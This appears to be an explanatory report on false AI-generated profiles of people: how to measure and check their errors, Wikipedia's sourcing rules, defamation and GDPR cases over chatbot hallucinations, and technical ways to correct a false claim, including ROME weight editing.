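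An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If the collection is much larger than the sample and λ is set to its best value, using the judge multiplies the number of human labels needed by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. The table shows the results for a collection with a 4% error rate and a margin of error of two percentage points. The first judge has the detection rates that Obeso and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4 with web search, and the second is hypothetical.

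| Judge | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 370 |
| Searching judge | 81% | 16% | about 330 |
| More precise judge | 90% | 1% | about 110 |

The searching judge saves only about a tenth of the human work, because most of its flags are false alarms. With λ fixed at 1, it would raise the number of labels needed to about 1,350. When errors are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching a few more errors.

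*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives general formulas for the number of trusted labels needed, which reduce to the ordinary ones when the machine's labels carry no information. Because λ has to be estimated from the sample, the method can also do worse than human labels alone. According to *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025), it does better only if the correlation is high enough for the sample size. For normally distributed data, the minimum correlation for n labels is 1/√(n − 2), or 0.14 with 50 labels and 0.05 with 370. True-or-false labels aren't normally distributed, so these figures are only a rough guide.

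Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, tried the approach on biographies of 524 computer scientists written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They paired each biography with known facts about the person and estimated the share of pairs that were consistent. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, judged the pairs, with up to three copies debating for up to two rounds. The researchers' method divides a budget among the different versions of this judge. With 250 trusted labels, it had a lower average error at every budget than the trusted labels alone or the simpler correction methods. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true share about 94% of the time at large budgets, but well under 95% of the time with only ten trusted labels.

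The trusted labels for those biographies came from a model, though, not from people. They were majority votes among five judgments by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the biographies but judged them with extended reasoning. Earlier work had found that such votes agreed with people more than 95% of the time, but disagreement on even 4% of labels would be as large as the error rate in the example above, and the correction can't remove mistakes in the trusted labels. The test also started from known facts instead of the biographies' own claims, so an invented medal would count as an error only if it conflicted with one of those facts. The experiment therefore supports the statistical method, but it doesn't show how often Gemini's biographies are wrong.

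### A study that used profiles as data

Some researchers use generated profiles as data. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models about 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, using the prompt "Tell me about" and the person's name. Each model then rated its own description, in a new conversation, for how favorable the writer seemed towards the person. The researchers compared these ratings across languages and across the countries where the models were made.

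GPT-4o checked the descriptions by comparing each one with the opening of the person's Wikipedia article. Under its instructions, the two texts only had to refer "vaguely" to the same person, and details such as years and places didn't need to match. This step removed 14.26% of the 307,307 responses. That share includes refusals as well as descriptions of the wrong person, so it isn't an error rate. Two further filters left 257,417 responses.

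The check was reasonable for a study of tone. A birth year off by one won't make a description more favorable, and verifying every claim in 300,000 texts would have been impractical. But an invented scandal or prize could change the rating, and the check would miss it. Varnholt's draft would probably pass, even with its medal, old job and Olympic career, because most of it clearly describes the hydrologist. Buyl and colleagues published their dataset, and anyone who reuses the descriptions as facts about these people would need to check them again.

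### When two sources are really one

Agreement between two sites may prove little if one copied the other, and the best-studied example is Grokipedia, xAI's AI-generated encyclopedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles within days of the site's launch in October 2025. Of these, 56% carried a notice that their content came from Wikipedia, and some articles without the notice also had passages identical to Wikipedia's. The same grammatical mistake, "Commissioned on 1996", appeared in both encyclopedias' descriptions of a power station. Yet Grokipedia cited Wikipedia and its sister sites only 445 times, about once in every 100,000 citations. A checker who finds the same birth year in both encyclopedias may therefore have only one source, without being able to tell from the citations.

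The researchers also found 1,050 citations to shared conversations with Grok, xAI's own chatbot. One supported a sentence about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt. The user in that conversation had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok's answer was, by its own description, partly "speculative". The encyclopedia's sentence is mild, but readers would not expect its footnote to lead to a chatbot's answer to that request.

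Grokipedia's other sources were of mixed quality. It cited at least one source blacklisted by Wikipedia's editors in 5.5% of its articles, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Its articles on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament used a smaller share of high-quality sources than Wikipedia's did. Using Wikipedia's own blacklist gives Wikipedia an advantage, and Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, a business connected with Wikipedia. However, an outside set of reliability ratings gave a similar result.

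Evidence on academic sources is less consistent. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sources and only two among Wikipedia's. But *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) classified the citations in matched articles and found that Grokipedia had the lower academic share in 69% of pairs of heavily edited articles, and in 88% of pairs in a second set of 200 core topics collected in September 2026. Both results can be right, because a list of the most-cited sites leaves out most citations. Grokipedia also had fewer citations per 1,000 words, although its much longer articles had more in total.

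None of this directly measures accuracy. Saeed and Razniewski did measure it, comparing Grokipedia with an encyclopedia they had generated themselves. Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's, but its share of true claims was lower than their encyclopedia's, by 6.9 percentage points when checked against Wikipedia and 2.9 points when checked against the web. Its share of false claims was more than twice as high. An independent comparison would be more convincing, since the encyclopedia that did better was their own. Grokipedia's articles have also changed since these early studies, including in a major rewrite in March 2026, but errors about people persist. In November 2026 the journalist Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, noted that Grokipedia had two entries on him, one of which confused him with a baseball coach of the same name.

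A checker can guard against circular sources by counting original sources instead of pages. If three articles trace a birth year to one interview, they count as one source. The same odd mistake on several pages suggests copying. For older facts, a page archived before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 is much less likely than a later one to contain a chatbot's invention. When a page gives no source for a claim, the checker should treat the claim as a lead and keep looking.

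### What Wikipedia requires

Wikipedia's volunteers dealt with copied and poorly sourced claims about people long before chatbots. In May 2024, the site's biographies of living persons policy told editors to immediately remove contentious material about a living person if it was unsourced or poorly sourced, whether it was negative, positive or neutral. The person who adds a claim has to provide the evidence for it. Under the same rule, someone checking a generated profile would remove Varnholt's medal because nobody can support the claim, without having to prove that the medal doesn't exist. The policy also warns of circular reporting, in which a publication repeats a claim from Wikipedia and an editor later cites that publication as evidence.

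If reliable sources disagree about a birth date, editors must give every reliably sourced date and note the conflict, rather than choose the most likely one. A database with a single field for the birth year can't follow this rule, so it needs to allow a second value or let the field stay empty. When someone is barely well-known enough for an article, or objects to having their full birth date online, the policy recommends giving only the year.

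Wikipedia forbids editors to use court records and other public documents to support claims about living people, which conflicts with the table of sources above. This caution is reasonable, because a court file may concern someone else with the same name, and an amateur can easily misread one. But an inquiry's own report is the most direct evidence of how the inquiry ended. Wikipedia's policy allows some use of an original document if a reliable publication has already discussed it, and a directory could do the same. The checker would use the record to confirm the outcome of a case that established news organizations have covered, but wouldn't search court files for new accusations.

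On March 20, 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia accepted a policy under which, as quoted by 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". The earlier rule had covered only articles written "from scratch", according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026). Editors may still use a model to polish their own writing or to help with translation. They must check even polished text, because a model can change a sentence's meaning so that its source no longer supports it, as Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles* explains. The German edition had adopted its own ban in February, with the support of almost two-thirds of voters.

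A ban on AI-generated text is hard to enforce by judging style. Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that English Wikipedia warns editors not to reject an article just because it sounds like a chatbot, since some people write that way. Editors are told to check whether the text meets the content rules. For a directory that accepts entries from outside contributors, a source for each claim is likewise more useful than a guess about whether AI wrote the entry.

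### Checking a draft or writing from sources

Checking a generated draft may take longer than writing the profile from sources. Wiki Education, an organization that trains new Wikipedia editors, tested 3,078 new articles from its programs with Pangram, which detects generated text. Pangram flagged 178, which staff spent a month reviewing. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that didn't exist, but more than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that a cited source was real and relevant but didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

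Wiki Education concluded that its staff would spend far more time verifying such articles than they would researching and writing the text themselves. This was the staff's judgment, and they didn't time the two methods. The articles covered many subjects and came from new editors, some of whom had used models that are now old. Some sentences that fail verification may also be true, but if the citation is wrong, the checker still has to search for a source, so the finding matters for anyone planning to check drafts in bulk.

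According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), its staff remove flagged text from live articles and now ask the person who submitted it to confirm every claim by quoting the paragraph that supports it. The text can return only if that person does this. A directory could require the same of anyone who submits a generated profile. Checking the profile would then mean comparing each claim with a short passage.

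In Varnholt's case, the extra effort went into searching for the Tolvane Medal, looking through Olympic results and checking whether she had married an architect. All the facts in her finished record come from the parliament's documents, the water agency's notices, a library catalogue and the flood commission's website. Someone who had started from those sources would have found the same facts, including the two that the draft left out, without doing those searches. They would also have been less likely to miss the outcome of the inquiry, because the document that describes the inquiry also gives the result.

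For a new directory with a few fixed fields, writing from sources is usually better than checking a model's draft. Checking a draft makes more sense when the collection already exists, or when the subject is so well documented that most claims are right and easy to confirm. A model can also help someone who writes from sources. Students in seven of Wiki Education's classes filled in a short survey when they used AI tools for tasks such as finding sources and spotting gaps. In 87% of the 102 responses, students said the tools were helpful, and none reported using them to draft text. Someone writing a profile can write the entry first, then ask a model for its own version and look up anything it mentions that the entry lacks. The model's mistakes then lead to a few extra searches, but they don't enter the record unless a source supports them.

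## What happens when a false profile is relied on, and can it be corrected?

On April 14, 2026, The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who switched parties "turncoats". The quotation came from an AI tool, which had summarised his views and presented the summary as his words. The paper's Canada bureau chief used it in an article that also ran in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

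According to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, a reader questioned the quotation on social media the next day, but the Times didn't correct the article until May 1. The editors wrote in a note, reproduced by Willison (2026), that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. The online article now quotes a speech that Poilievre gave in April. The Times declined to comment further to Columbia Journalism Review, but it emailed its freelancers a reminder of its rules on submitted material, although the reporter who made the mistake was on staff.

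In December 2025, Canadian media reported that the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia had cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after a Google summary wrongly described him as a sex offender. The summary had apparently confused him with another man who had the same surname. The First Nation apologised to him, but the concert date had already passed.

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, found in 2023 that ChatGPT described him as having gone to prison over a bribery scandal that he had actually exposed. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to fix the error. According to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of such disputes, he decided in 2024 not to sue, mainly because of the cost. By then OpenAI had changed how newer versions of ChatGPT described him, while an older version returned an error message when asked about him.

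The organisers told MacIsaac why he had lost the booking. But someone left off a list of speakers because of a false profile may never find out, so the known cases are probably a small part of the total.

### Three American lawsuits

Defamation law is the main route to compensation in the United States. A plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact to someone else and was at fault in doing so. Public figures must also prove "actual malice", which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A law known as Section 230 shields websites from liability for what their users post, but Volokh and Bambauer explain in *Can AI Libel You?* why it doesn't protect companies from claims over text their own AI generates.

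Of the three cases here, only *Walters v. OpenAI* has ended in a judgment. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Within 90 minutes, the journalist realised that the suit made no such accusation.

A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, before any trial. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the order, which gives three independent reasons:

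1. **No statement of fact.** A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He knew that ChatGPT made things up, and it had told him that it couldn't open the link or see material from that period.
2. **No fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. The court rejected the argument that releasing a product known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, because a developer would then be liable however careful it was. It also found no actual malice, relying partly on an OpenAI expert whose evidence Walters hadn't challenged.
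3. **No damages.** Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm, and he couldn't claim punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was too weak to settle much. By mid-November 2026, 報新聞 had found no report of an appeal.

In *Starbuck v. Google*, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots produced false statements that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes and had a criminal record. His complaint lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025. Google doesn't claim that these outputs are true, but it argued that he hadn't adequately alleged that anyone else received them, that Google acted with actual malice, or that he suffered damage.

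Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on July 24, 2026. At this stage, a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and considers only whether he could conceivably win. The ruling lets Starbuck seek evidence from Google but doesn't decide whether Google defamed him.

Two of his allegations show how low that bar is. He claims that Google's AI generated messages saying it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe these messages after complaining that the AI routinely got facts about him wrong. Adams accepted that both claims in the messages might be true. But the messages are poor evidence, because models are unreliable about their own training and the AI may have invented the number of users.

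Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar claims. They settled in August 2025 for an undisclosed sum, and he agreed to advise Meta on political bias and hallucinations.

*Keene v. Google* concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, went to prison for a drug conspiracy and helped the FBI gather evidence there against a suspected serial killer. He alleges that in May and June 2025, people who searched for his net worth or asked whether he was still alive read in the summaries that he was serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. The summaries may have confused him with the man he informed on.

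Each summary cited a Wikipedia page that didn't contain the false statements. On September 14, 2026, a federal court let the claims over three of the four summaries proceed, in a ruling quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). The fourth summary had described the plaintiff as convicted of drug trafficking.

Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the complaint alleges further false statements about him up to September 28, 2026, including one that he was a "drug-dealing kingpin". He asks for at least $2.5 million in one part of the complaint and apparently $250 million in another. As of October 15, the court record showed no response to it from Google.

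| | Walters | Starbuck | Keene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Chatbot | Chatbots | Search summary |
| Stage | Judgment for OpenAI | Motion to dismiss denied | Allowed in part, then amended |
| Warnings to users | Shown, and the journalist understood them | Google says they appeared; not yet examined | Google says they appeared; Keene disputes it |
| Company told of the error | No request for a retraction | Alleged, before all 22 outputs | Alleged, from May 27, 2025 |

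### What warnings and complaints change

Google argued in January 2026 that, because of its disclaimers, ordinary users wouldn't believe AI Overviews convey facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). This argument goes further than *Walters*, where the court considered one sceptical journalist and the specific warnings he had received. The court in Keene's case found the situations "wholly distinct". Someone who types a name into Google wants facts and may not have chosen to use a language model.

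Google also argued that users could have clicked through to Wikipedia and seen the mistake. The court replied that a citation makes further research seem unnecessary. The court's view of how people read is more realistic, and it fits the evidence that linked sources often fail to support an assistant's claims.

Walters had objected that a disclaimer shouldn't excuse a false accusation. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue and repeats it anyway. He lost, but his objection is reasonable when the disclaimer is a general notice at the bottom of a page. Such a notice appears under true and false claims alike, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart.

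Complaints can be evidence of what the company knew. Reason (2025) points out that it is the company's knowledge that counts, not the AI's, and that continuing to publish a false statement after executives and lawyers learn of it might amount to actual malice. Starbuck alleges that he raised the problem publicly from December 2023 and that Google's legal department received two letters before the first of the 22 outputs. Keene alleges three complaints, each followed by an apology.

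However, a letter about one false sentence may not show that the company knew about a different one generated the following week. Starbuck's letters aren't in the court record, so it isn't yet clear which statements they identified. He will also have to prove the state of mind of the people at Google who were responsible for the outputs, and the court hasn't decided who those people are.

Anyone who finds a false claim about themselves should save the answer along with the date, the product and the exact question, because the next answer may be different. They should then report it to the company in writing. If they later sue, the report is evidence of what the company knew, even if it didn't lead to a correction.

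### The European route

European data protection law covers inaccurate personal data even if it doesn't damage anyone's reputation. Under Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay. A wrong birthday could therefore be enough for a complaint, even though a court would be unlikely to find it defamatory.

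The Austrian privacy group noyb filed such a complaint in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that it could only block the date from answers to requests naming the person by blocking everything else about them too. The Austrian regulator passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which told TechCrunch in March 2025 that it was still handling the case.

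That month noyb filed a second complaint, this time in Norway, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and to fine the company. OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that adding web search had since improved its accuracy. noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT no longer produced the murder story, but argued that the false data might still be in the model.

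Regulators disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that they don't, and that people can therefore demand corrections to what a chatbot writes but not to the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that the answer depends on the model. Blocking a false sentence could satisfy the law if the Hamburg view is right, but otherwise Holmen has a stronger case for changing the model.

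Warnings count for less here than in *Walters*. A task force of the same board wrote in May 2024 that telling users about possible errors helps but isn't enough to meet the accuracy principle.

The GDPR protects people, not companies, but a German ruling on two publishers shows that other European law can also apply to generated summaries. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that on May 28, 2026, a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction holding Google directly responsible for false claims in AI Overviews. The summaries had linked the publishers to dubious business practices after confusing them with other companies, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. ASIS International (2026) adds that Google did not correct the claims after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. Google planned to appeal.

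### Removing one false claim

Google argued in Starbuck's case that he should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams found no binding precedent requiring him to do so that early, but how to fix it is a fair technical question. Suppose a chatbot writes that Ilse Varnholt, the invented hydrologist, was convicted of expenses fraud, when the inquiry cleared her. The chatbot's developer has four main options.

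| Measure | What it changes | What can stay wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filter her name | The app stops before displaying it | The model itself, and any product without the filter |
| Add an instruction or a search result | What the model reads before it answers | Answers written without that text |
| Edit the weights | What the model predicts after her name | Related claims, and the same claim approached from another direction |
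| Retrain | Potentially all the weights | Older versions, and new inventions |

**Filtering** is the quickest fix. In 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error instead of producing certain names, including Brian Hood and the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Willison notes in *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”* that this affected only the consumer apps, and developers could still use the same models to generate text about these people through OpenAI's API. A filter also can't distinguish people with the same name, so one for Varnholt would block every true statement about both her and the Olympic rower.

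People can now ask OpenAI to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers. According to 報新聞, the company reviews each request individually and may refuse it, and a successful request doesn't remove the data from other websites or search engines.

**Adding text** to the model's input keeps the true information. The developer can put "An inquiry cleared Varnholt" in the model's standing instructions or make sure a search finds the inquiry report. This works only when the model receives the text and follows it. Standing instructions also can't hold a correction for everyone who complains, so the system would have to look up the correction for each request, and could apply it to a different person named Varnholt.

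**Editing the weights** aims to change one fact inside the model. The best-known method, ROME, comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). It treats one layer of the model as a lookup table. A name produces a pattern of activity k, and the layer's weights W turn it into an output Wk that carries facts about the person. To make the layer produce a different output, v, the method sets

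W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C describes how such patterns usually vary. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v, as intended. But for another name, with the pattern k′, the output also moves, by

(v − Wk) × s, where s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

If s is 0, the edit doesn't change that layer's output for the other person. If s is 0.3, the output for that person moves by 30% of the change made for Varnholt. The rower has the same name, so her s can be close to 1, and the layer's output for her may move by most of the correction meant for the hydrologist.

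An edit can also be too narrow. Meng and colleagues found that their edits work in one direction, so a model that no longer mentions a conviction when asked about Varnholt might still name her when asked which politicians committed expenses fraud. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested whether edits carried over to facts that should change as a result. If a model learns that someone is Johnny Depp's son, for example, it should also name Depp's daughter as his sister. The editing methods often failed, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

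Editing a model does not necessarily erase the information it contained before. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) recovered supposedly deleted facts from an edited model 38% of the time.

Repeated edits can damage the rest of the model. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made one edit after another with ROME and a related method, and found that the models gradually forgot earlier edits and then abruptly lost much of their general ability. Another group found that even a single ROME edit could cause such a collapse, but later traced the problem to a flaw in the implementation and fixed it. These experiments used models far smaller than today's commercial ones, which may tolerate more edits. But a company that receives thousands of complaints would need a method that still works after thousands of edits to the same model.

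Retraining can remove a claim that the model learned from a particular page, if the developer finds every copy of that page. It is less useful against claims the model invented, because there may be no document to delete. ChatGPT could falsely write that Holmen had committed murder even if nothing in its training data said so. Further training on the correct facts could make the model forget other facts, since small models trained on new biographies quickly forget old ones.

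### Copies that a correction doesn't reach

Even a perfect correction fixes only the system in which it is made. If OpenAI corrected Varnholt's profile in ChatGPT, Google's and Anthropic's models would not change, and neither would a model that someone had already downloaded. Text already copied from the chatbot is even harder to correct. A speaker directory may have stored the false claim of a conviction, a newspaper may have printed it, and another company may have collected either page as training data or a search result.

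Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that rectifies personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A credit agency can notify the banks that bought a report. A chatbot's developer may be able to find the conversations in which a false claim appeared, if it still has them, but it can't see where users pasted the answers.

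Someone therefore has to tell the directory's editor that the entry is wrong, and the editor has to correct it separately. With a record of which model wrote the entry, and when, the editor can at least find other entries from the same source. If the chatbot's developer has filtered Varnholt's name, asking the chatbot again won't reveal the problem, because it will return an error while the directory still lists her as a convicted fraudster.
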